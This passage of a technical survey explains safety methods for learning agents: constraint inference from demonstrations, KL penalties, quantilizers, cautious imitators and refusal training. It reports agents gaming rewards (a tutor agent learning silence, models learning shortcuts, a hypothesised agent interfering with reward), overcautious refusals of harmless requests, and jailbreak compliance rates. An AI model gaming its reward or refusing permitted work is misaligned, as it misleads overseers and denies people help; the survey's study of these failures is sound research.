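A demonstration that removes the regret for one task may not reduce it for another. In the example, suppose every minute of speeding or tailgating saves a minute, so the reward is x + y. The best safe policy earns 1. With the three original drivers the learner earns 0.8, so its regret is 0.2, and adding the driver at (0.5, 0.5) reduces this to zero. If only speeding saves time, the reward is x and the best safe policy is (1, 0). The learner earns 0.6 with or without that driver, so its regret stays at 0.4.

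Regret does not count forbidden policies that would not have earned more. Forbidding (0.1, 0.1) adds no regret in either task, though passengers might well prefer that policy. Regret can also fall below zero when a demonstration is unsafe. With the driver at (0.9, 0.3), the learner earns 1.2 for the first task, more than any safe policy could.

Lindner and colleagues prove that regret falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate if the rewards are weighted sums of the features, the demonstrators are optimal and new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. Under such a reward, some corner of the true safe set is always optimal, so each demonstration reveals a corner, except when there are ties. The learner has no regret on a new task once the demonstrations include the best corner for that task.

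The true safe set in the example has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each is best for a third of tasks, the chance that the best corner for a new task has not appeared after k demonstrations is (2/3)ᵏ, which is 13 per cent after five demonstrations and below 2 per cent after ten. Corners that are best only for rare tasks take longer to appear. Lindner and colleagues' general bound, which holds for any mix of tasks, requires 244 demonstrations to reduce this chance to 5 per cent with three corners.

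This result is consistent with the finding that positive examples may never be enough to learn a straight boundary, because that finding allows the examples to fall anywhere on the safe side. Optimal demonstrators instead go to the corners, and there are only finitely many corners. If all the demonstrators kept well within the limits, like the first three drivers, the learner would have permanent regret.

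Lindner and colleagues also prove convergence for demonstrators who are more likely, but not certain, to choose policies with higher rewards. However, their bound on the number of demonstrations can reach billions even with two features. The number of corners can also grow quickly with the number of features. In simple tests with a single situation, the learner needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of true limits made no noticeable difference.

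### Tests in a gridworld

The first main experiments used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Each grid had four limits, and Lindner and colleagues repeated every test with 100 random seeds. They tested the learned limits on similar tasks and on tasks with new goals. They also took limits learned in a grid where a fifth of the agent's moves were random and tested them in one where it always moved as intended.

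CoCoRL was safe in all three tests, and its reward approached the highest that a safe policy could achieve as demonstrations accumulated. It was compared with three adaptations of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would make the demonstrations optimal. The first averaged the rewards inferred from all the demonstrators, the second inferred a penalty that the demonstrators shared, and the third inferred a shared penalty when the demonstrators' rewards were already known. None of the three was reliably safe, even the one given the rewards.

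A reward cannot always express a limit. For example, a machine might have two motors, each of which may run at most half the time, and one of which must always be running. The only safe policy uses each motor exactly half the time. A reward that makes this policy optimal must be the same for both motors, but then running one motor all the time is also optimal.

A shared penalty also cannot fit both tasks if one gives equal reward for both motors and the other gives 1 more for the second. The penalty would have to be equal for both motors in the first task and 1 higher for the second motor in the other. Kim and colleagues point out that this does not affect their own method, because it scales the learned constraint differently for each task.

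Lindner and colleagues also tested an idealised form of imitation that stores all the demonstrated policies and uses the best one for each new task. It did exactly as well as CoCoRL on similar tasks and on new goals, but became unsafe when the random moves stopped. CoCoRL stayed safe because it checks a policy's totals in the new grid, whereas imitation reuses a policy that was safe in the old one.

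### Tests at a simulated junction

In the driving experiments, a car approaches a four-way junction and turns left, turns right or goes straight on. The true limits allow it to spend at most 20 per cent of steps exceeding the speed limit, 20 per cent too close to another car, 10 per cent off the road and 5 per cent in a collision. A car counts as safe if it stays within these limits on average, so it would qualify even if it drove perfectly on 19 trips and spent the whole of a twentieth, equally long trip in collision.

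| Test | CoCoRL | Inverse reinforcement learning | Idealised imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of task and traffic | Safe | Decent reward, often unsafe | Safe, with a higher reward than CoCoRL |
| Going straight on, after demonstrations of turns only | Safe, with a good reward | Substantially more violations | Cannot do the task |
| Aggressive traffic, after demonstrations in defensive traffic | Safe | Often unsafe | Unsafe |

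These results come from five random seeds. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no permitted policy. The car then used a default controller, which stopped before the junction and earned no reward. The designers had to know in advance that stopping there was safe, which it would not be on a motorway.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which themselves lowered the reward, but it ignored the speed limit and the distance to other cars when these conflicted with the reward. Lindner and colleagues suggest that it did worse on the new task because the learned penalty was no longer the right size for the reward.

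CoCoRL's success at going straight on depended on the choice of features. The full list had nine, including whether the car had turned left, turned right or gone straight. Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four: speeding, being too close, colliding and leaving the road. In effect, they assumed that direction does not matter for safety. With all nine features, every demonstrated turn would have had a total of zero for going straight, and so would every mixture of turns. CoCoRL would then have forbidden going straight, however many turns the demonstrations included.

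The same choice probably helped with aggressive traffic. Qadri and colleagues observe that arguments for transferring what a system has learned often assume features that do not depend on how the system moves. Collision means the same thing in either kind of traffic, while a limit on the car's position or speed at each moment might suit only the traffic in which it was learned.

### Does the learner only replay old behaviour?

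Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that a learner forced to replay the experts' behaviour "cannot meaningfully generalize" and might do extremely badly on any new task. Liu and colleagues repeat the objection in their survey and describe the inferred constraint as pessimistic.

In the gridworld, the objection is correct. The features there are how often the agent takes each action in each cell, so a policy in the hull must match some mixture of the demonstrated policies on all of these frequencies. The reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so at least one demonstrated policy always earns the highest reward possible in the hull. This is why imitation did equally well. The objection is wrong at the junction, where the car went straight on although every demonstration was a turn. Adding a feature can only shrink the set of permitted policies, so a long list of features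 leads the learner to forbid more safe behaviour, and a short list leads it to permit more unsafe behaviour.

The objection has limited force because the hull is provably the largest certifiable set. A method that permits more from the same demonstrations must either use additional information or risk permitting something unsafe. Kim and colleagues also use the reward for each task and a family of constraints that contains the true one.

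Such information can greatly enlarge the set of policies known to be safe. Suppose the designer of the two-feature example knows that the limit has the form x + y ≤ b, with b unknown. The driver at (0.2, 0.6) shows that b is at least 0.8, so every policy with a total of up to 0.8 is safe. These policies include (0.1, 0.1) and make up 64 per cent of the safe combinations, compared with 16 per cent for the hull. But if tailgating also has its own limit of 0.6, a learner that assumes only the limit on the total wrongly permits (0, 0.8), which the hull excludes. The choice of method therefore depends on how far the designer can trust the assumed form of the constraint.

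Labelled examples of unsafe behaviour are another source of information. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply the idea of a safe region with flat sides to the internal activations of language models. They train the sides of the region to separate texts labelled safe from texts labelled unsafe, because computing the exact hull would be impractical. The computing time can grow as the number of examples raised to half the number of features, and a language model has thousands of features. When the model's activations leave the region during a reply, an algorithm looks for the smallest change that brings them back.

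In tests on three models, this made nine kinds of attack less successful on average while preserving scores on a general knowledge test. But the trained region is no longer a hull of safe examples, so the proof that everything inside it is safe does not apply.

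## Agents penalised for departing from imitated human behaviour

CoCoRL forbids every policy outside a fixed boundary. A developer can instead let an agent depart from demonstrated behaviour but penalise it for doing so, and many language models learn this way. Training starts with a model that has learned to imitate people by predicting text they wrote, and has usually been fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a copy of this model to write high-scoring answers. They subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the copy diverges from the original, which they call the reference model.

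The penalty guards against mistakes in the reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score comes from another network that has learned which answers people prefer, and an agent that maximises the score alone may exploit that network's errors. The training objective is therefore to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ b)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, r is the score, π is the agent's policy, b is the reference model's policy and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

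### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(π ‖ b) = Σ π(y) · log₂(π(y) / b(y))

Suppose a model has only two possible replies, a polite one and a rude one, and the reference model is rude once in 1,024 times. If the agent is rude half the time, the divergence is

½ · log₂(512) + ½ · log₂(0.5005) ≈ 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 bits

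If the agent π is always rude and the reference model b is rude once in 1,024 responses, the divergence KL(π ‖ b) is log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. If the reference model were never rude, any rudeness from the agent would make this divergence infinite. The order of the two policies matters. When the agent is rude half the time, KL(π ‖ b) is about 4 bits, but KL(b ‖ π) is only about 1 bit. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which give the result in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

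With the penalty in nats, the policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

b(y) · exp(r(y) / λ)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference model towards high-reward answers. Suppose λ is 0.1 and one answer scores a point more than all the others. Training multiplies that answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model gave it once in 22,000 times, the ideal agent would give it about half the time. An answer with zero probability would stay impossible, but language models give almost every sequence of words a nonzero probability.

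### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a related design with a simple guarantee, the quantilizer, in a paper presented in 2016. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, a quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

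With q = 0.1, the top fraction holds a tenth of the trusted probability. Picking only from there makes each of those actions ten times as likely and rules out the rest. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so if harm is never negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the trusted behaviour

If the trusted behaviour has an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 0.01, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 0.1. These limits hold however badly the designer chose the reward. Taylor also proved that the design is optimal in one sense, which *Explained simply quantilizers* describes. If all a designer knows about the harm is that the trusted behaviour keeps its average within a limit, no other policy can earn more reward for the same worst-case expected harm.

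A KL limit protects against rare harms much less than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 diverges from the trusted behaviour by log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, and takes an action that has probability 0.001 under that behaviour at most 1 per cent of the time. An agent that only has to stay within 3.3 bits could take that action 43 per cent of the time, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly.

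Quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions separately. Suppose a harm requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.001 under the trusted behaviour. The chance of all three is then one in a billion, but quantilizing each step with q = 0.1 can raise it to one in a million. MIRI also warns that the design depends strongly on which distribution is trusted. If people would never take a certain action but an imitator of them takes it once in a thousand times, a quantilizer based on the imitator may take it once in a hundred.

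### Why a good imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that KL penalties have the same weakness. Their argument has four steps:

1. An imitator in a new situation cannot be sure what people would do there. If it is a good predictor, it gives some probability even to actions that they would never take.
2. A careful predictor favours simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.
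3. Behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward is simple to describe, because "do whatever maximises reward" is a short description.
4. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise the probability of such behaviour at little penalty.

They worry about agents that get nearly maximal reward, because reward only approximates what designers want. A sufficiently capable agent might get the most reward by interfering with how reward is assigned.

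The penalty measures the agent's distance from the imitator, which can be tiny even if its distance from the people is infinite. Write h for the people's policy. Suppose people never take a certain action, while the imitator and the agent each take it once in a thousand times. Then

KL(π ‖ b) = 0, KL(h ‖ b) ≈ 0.0014 bits and KL(π ‖ h) = ∞

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two places close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence does not obey it, and that the third quantity can be infinite however small the first two are. Training an imitator makes KL(h ‖ b) small, which strongly discourages the imitator from leaving out things people do, but only weakly discourages it from occasionally doing things they don't.

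### Twenty bits, however much data

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction. The imitator treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people choose their actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and programs that predict the data well gain weight relative to the others.

Let U be any reward function and E any event that has just happened for the first time. Let v be any value below the highest that an agent could expect to achieve. The theorem is that some policy π has an expected value above v and satisfies, in bits,

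KL(π ‖ b) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v · b(x)) + d

K of a quantity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and b(x) is the probability that the model gave to the history so far, x. The term K(v · b(x)) accounts for the number that determines when a search for good policies stops. The constant d accounts for the code for the search itself and does not depend on the event or the amount of data.

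Suppose the right-hand side is 20 bits. Every program that predicts human behaviour then has a variant, at most 20 bits longer, that predicts the same actions until E happens and reward-maximising actions afterwards. The variant starts with at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. Both make identical predictions until E happens, so recording more human actions before then does not change the ratio of their weights.

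When E happens, the variants together hold at least a millionth of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least a millionth of the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it, so

log₂(π(actions) / b(actions)) ≤ log₂(2²⁰) = 20

The average of this logarithm is the KL divergence, so the total penalty is at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, even if the agent goes on for years. Most of the penalty comes from the switch to maximising reward. Once the agent has done this for a while, the imitator assigns a high probability to its continuing. By contrast, the constraint that Li and colleagues found in conservative offline learning counts every step outside the data.

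More data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event still to come, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event can be as trivial as the clock reaching step 10¹³, which takes barely more code to describe than step 10⁴. Until then, the agent can copy the imitator without using any of its allowed departure from it, and so save the whole allowance for that event.

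Replacing KL divergence with another measure might not help. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could move 10 per cent of its probability to a reward-maximising action that people never take, even if the reference copied people perfectly. A finite KL limit would prevent this, because the perfect copy would give that action zero probability.

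### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation. The unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's side and was also the reference model. Another model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

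The researchers had trouble tuning the usual fixed penalty, so they limited the agent's total divergence in each conversation instead. They ran three experiments with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few replies, after which staying silent used little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not ensure silence but still used almost all of its allowance to make silence more likely.

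An agent that always behaves in a way the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations diverges from that model by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher kept silent in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the people than from the reference model that imitated them, but they could not measure this directly.

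They also asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 10-nat agent | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference model against 20-nat agent | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

When they doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same allowance for total divergence, the average divergence per token halved, but empty replies remained about as frequent with an allowance of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

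Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly validate the theorem, because both the reference model and the training were too weak. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity does not come from maximising reward, so the experiment does not test the third step of the argument. The experiment also produced a bad result rather than a catastrophic one.

### Real imitators are less open-minded

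Solomonoff induction is an ideal that no computer can carry out, and real imitators may lack the uncertainty on which the argument depends. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found this lack of uncertainty in simulated robots. Its neural imitators predicted an average action and a spread around it. The spread shrank almost to zero away from the demonstrations, so the predictions were most confident in the situations with the least data.

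If the agent and the imitator have the same spread σ, and their average actions differ by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²) nats. For m = 0.5, a spread of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.5 nats, while a spread of 0.01 gives 1,250. Such large penalties made learning slow and unstable, and held the agent to the imitator's poor guesses about situations the expert never met. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and their agents then learned much better. With an overconfident imitator, the penalty therefore wrongly forbids useful actions in new situations, while a properly uncertain imitator leaves room for harmful actions, which is what worries Cohen and colleagues.

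The theorem also shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the bound, not that training will find it. "Search for the policy with the highest reward" is a short instruction, but following it could take an infeasible amount of computation. A real language model can only predict behaviour that it can compute, so it may give such a policy far less probability than the theorem implies. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small but do not calculate it, so 20 bits is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system.

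### How developers use the penalty now

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used KL penalties, but practice has since become more varied. The training framework TRL sets the penalty to zero by default, according to *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026). *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the popular algorithm DAPO omits the penalty and that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a weight of only 0.001. At that weight, one extra point of reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence, about 70 times the 13.9 nats in the example. The ideal agent would therefore accept the penalty for switching long before the theorem's bound became important.

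A penalty in the code may also have little effect. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that programs can't add up the divergence over every possible answer, so they estimate it from samples. If a developer puts one common estimate directly into the training loss, its average effect on the policy's updates is zero. It adds only noise, which made some of their training runs unstable.

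Developers who keep the penalty may do so for stability more than safety. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when the penalty was removed while training a trillion-parameter model, the model's outputs lost their variety and its reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, reward rose steadily.

Huang and colleagues tested whether stronger penalties prevent a model from learning shortcuts. They took a mathematics model just before its scores on new problems began to fall and continued training it with a penalty for departing from that version. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

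They explain that the penalty discourages answers that the reference model rarely gives, but hardly discourages the agent from abandoning most of the reference model's methods. If the reference model uses ten methods equally often, an agent that uses only one of them is penalised by just 3.3 bits. This supports the idea that reward-seeking amplifies whatever the reference model already permits. But the reference model had been trained for reward and was not an imitator of humans, and the harm was lower accuracy, not unsafe behaviour.

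### When the reward is badly wrong

The penalty can fail even if the reference model is perfect. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen when errors in the reward have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the reference gives a useless answer once in 2¹⁰⁰ times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. An agent that gives this answer 1 per cent of the time gains 100 points on average but departs from the reference by only about 0.9 bits. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which a suitable penalty works, but they warn that future reward models may not.

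Developers can also build caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which a KL penalty greatly improved agents trained on an ordinary learned reward, but agents trained on a pessimistic one did better without the penalty.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference, replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The new reference is an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the person by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a small fraction α of the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums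 usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the person chooses the action instead.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete the file | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.2 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gives the two hypotheses equal weight would delete the file 10 per cent of the time, and an agent trained for reward could delete it more often. The cautious imitator never deletes the file without asking, so an agent with a finite divergence from that imitator cannot do so either.

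If one of the remaining hypotheses is correct, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. So

KL(π ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ h)

and a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. The chance that the correct hypothesis always stays in the set is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, the chance is at least 99 per cent.

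The cost is interruptions. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of actions. The imitator must therefore ask less and less often in the long run, but the bound itself is very loose. With three actions and the values of α and w above, it would allow the imitator to ask on one step in ten for about 7 × 10³⁴ steps.

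The imitator did much better in a toy example, where it learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million hypotheses about the human agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. But the correct hypothesis was among those it started with, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic for a real person. They also give no general method for choosing α.

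Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this when a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out an important hypothesis. An agent kept close to such an imitator must be able to stop when it finds no permitted action, and somebody must be available to respond.

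A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the design also forbids useful new behaviour. People can reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if it takes steps that no person would have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. But if the system asks about an unfamiliar step, somebody can approve it, whereas an ordinary penalty discourages the step without anyone being notified.

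In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), an agent can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times, and it does not have to consider every possible explanation of the mentor's behaviour. Each action has some chance of avoiding an irreparable error, and the objective is to maximise the product of those chances. The product reflects how small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without such an error.

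*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward. According to an abstract of the work in *GSAI Seminar December 2025* (Lummis, 2025), the number of questions the agent asks and its total loss from imperfect choices both grow more slowly than time, so the agent asks about an ever smaller share of its steps.

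These results depend on the agent being able to apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The 2025 paper assumes that an action the mentor calls safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

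## Language models that learned to refuse harmless wording

Refusal training is based on the assumption that a request resembling a harmful one is probably harmful too. Developers fine-tune a language model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to refuse harmful requests it has never seen. But it may also refuse harmless requests that share some of the wording. For example, a model that has learned not to help with killing people may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

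To limit this, developers mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the loss as

α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

Here ℓ(x, y) is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to request x. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so lowering the loss in training makes the paired responses more likely. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count, and at α = 1 the model learns from refusals alone.

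### How many refusals to include

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, which were harmful instructions mostly paired with refusals. Without the safety examples, 44 of 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 of them, or 2 to 5 per cent of the data, made responses much less harmful and hardly affected the model's general abilities. With 2,000, or 9 per cent, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless requests, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled harmful ones.

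Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, still complied fairly often with harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. Training on instructions worked better. The models therefore relied on surface wording, which could lead them to refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the models refused harmless requests because the training data had too few that looked harmful.

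### What a refusal teaches about harmless words

Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training example pairs the whole request, including "can you help me" and "create a video", with a refusal. It does not show which words justify the refusal. Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts that become associated with refusal "refusal triggers".

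A toy model shows how a language model can learn to refuse harmless wording. Suppose the toy model gives each phrase a weight and refuses a request if the weights of its phrases add up to at least 1. All weights start at zero. One harmful training request contains "explain the steps", "filing cabinet", "documents" and "steal", and training on the refusal raises each of their weights to 1. The harmful request now scores 4, but a harmless request with only the first three phrases scores 3, so the model refuses that too.

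Adding a generic harmless example, such as a request to name three fruits, changes nothing, because it contains none of the four phrases. Adding the harmless filing-cabinet request, paired with an answer, can bring the three shared weights back to zero. The harmful request then scores 1 and the harmless one 0, so the model gets both right. However, this fix can also make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse. If the thief writes "take" instead of "steal", the request now scores 0 and the model answers it.

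### Removing the harm from a request

To test whether real models learn such triggers, Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to remove the harmful intent from their training requests. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each request, then rewrote it with as few changes as possible. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten request, they repeated the process.

One original request asked how to force open an office's locked filing cabinet and steal confidential documents. The rewritten version asked how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then produced three paraphrases of each rewritten request:

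- Level 1 kept every object and action but changed the wording.
- Level 2 could drop one element. In the example, it dropped "legally".
- Level 3 could drop anything. It became "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters refused these harmless requests. Other developers had modified this version so that it rarely refused anything.

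| Request | Before refusal training | Refusals only (α = 1) | With harmless examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column is better evidence for triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. With harmless examples in the training mixture, the refusal rate fell from 71 to 45 per cent as the requests became less like the training data. Llama 2 showed the same pattern after training on refusals that each followed a few words of apparent agreement. At α = 0.2, its refusal rate fell from 67 to 32 per cent.

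Xue and colleagues also compared Llama 2's hidden states for ordinary chat requests with its hidden states for the triggers, from the fifteenth layer onwards. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes a request. The requests the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a request can set off a refusal without repeating a trigger's exact words.

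### 22,000 generic examples or 248 matched ones

The remedy they propose is to use the rewritten requests as the harmless half of the training data. They compared 248 of these, each paired with a helpful answer, with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The results for Llama 3 were:

| Requests | Before refusal training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
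| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| General chat | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Difficult lookalikes | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
| Sorry-Bench | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 80% | 0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 85% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, though the model still refused more than it had before refusal training. They also increased harmful compliance, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how common harmful requests are. If 1 in 100 requests is harmful and the rates for general chat and Sorry-Bench apply, then for every 10,000 requests, the model trained on matched examples would wrongly refuse about 3,600 fewer and answer about 7 more harmful ones.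 That might be a good trade if the harmful answers contain insults, but not if they help someone build a weapon.

Matched examples reduced safety more when Xue and colleagues taught refusal by reinforcement learning, with a reward from an automatic check on each response. The model complied with 8 per cent of harmful requests on Sorry-Bench after training with generic examples and 25 per cent after training with matched ones. But refusals of difficult lookalikes fell from 98 to 57 per cent.

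The match has to be close. Training on the level 2 paraphrases instead made Llama 3 refuse 55 per cent of general chat requests, and training on level 3 made it refuse 60 per cent. That is about as many as with generic examples, although the paraphrases still came from the harmful requests.

But triggers don't obviously explain the maths result. A school problem about sharing apples has little in common with a burglary, and the matched examples were not maths lessons. Xue and colleagues suggest that technical words such as "drop" and "inject" sound dangerous, which explains refusals of database queries better than refusals of school maths. Alternatively, the model may have learned to refuse anything that did not look like the generic examples.

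The extreme refusal rates may also depend on details of training. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained another version of Llama 3 on a similar mixture, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. The model still answered 79 per cent of the harmless lookalikes in one test and 59 per cent in another.

Xue and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method can miss refusals that are worded differently. If a model responds to a harmful request only by explaining that theft is illegal, the response counts as harmful compliance.

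### Giving the reason without the refusal

Responses of that kind may be better training examples than typical refusals, which begin with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026) separated these two parts in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, and changed only the responses to the harmful requests.

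In one version, each response consisted only of the reason. In another, the reason also named the requested act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". A larger language model judged whether the trained models complied, so the results did not depend on stock phrases. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 and Mistral, including their compliance with two sets of harmful requests.

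| Training responses to harmful requests | Llama: lookalikes answered | Llama: harmful requests answered | Mistral: lookalikes answered | Mistral: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 40% | 2% and 2% | 52% | 1% and 0% |
| Refusal sentence only | 46% | 3% and 2% | 55% | 5% and 1% |
| Reason only | 65% | 2% and 6% | 76% | 4% and 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 75% | 4% and 5% | 84% | 6% and 8% |

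When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both parts apologised and warned about possible harm, while the model trained on reasons gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the second model said this was illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions.

Training on reasons alone slightly raised compliance with harmful requests, but perhaps by less than the table suggests. When GPT-5.1 judged the same experiment, the rates with and without the refusal sentence differed by at most 3 percentage points, and neither was consistently higher. The two kinds of training also did about equally well against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Llama complied with 20 per cent of these after training on reasons alone and 21 per cent after training on both the reasons and the refusal sentence.

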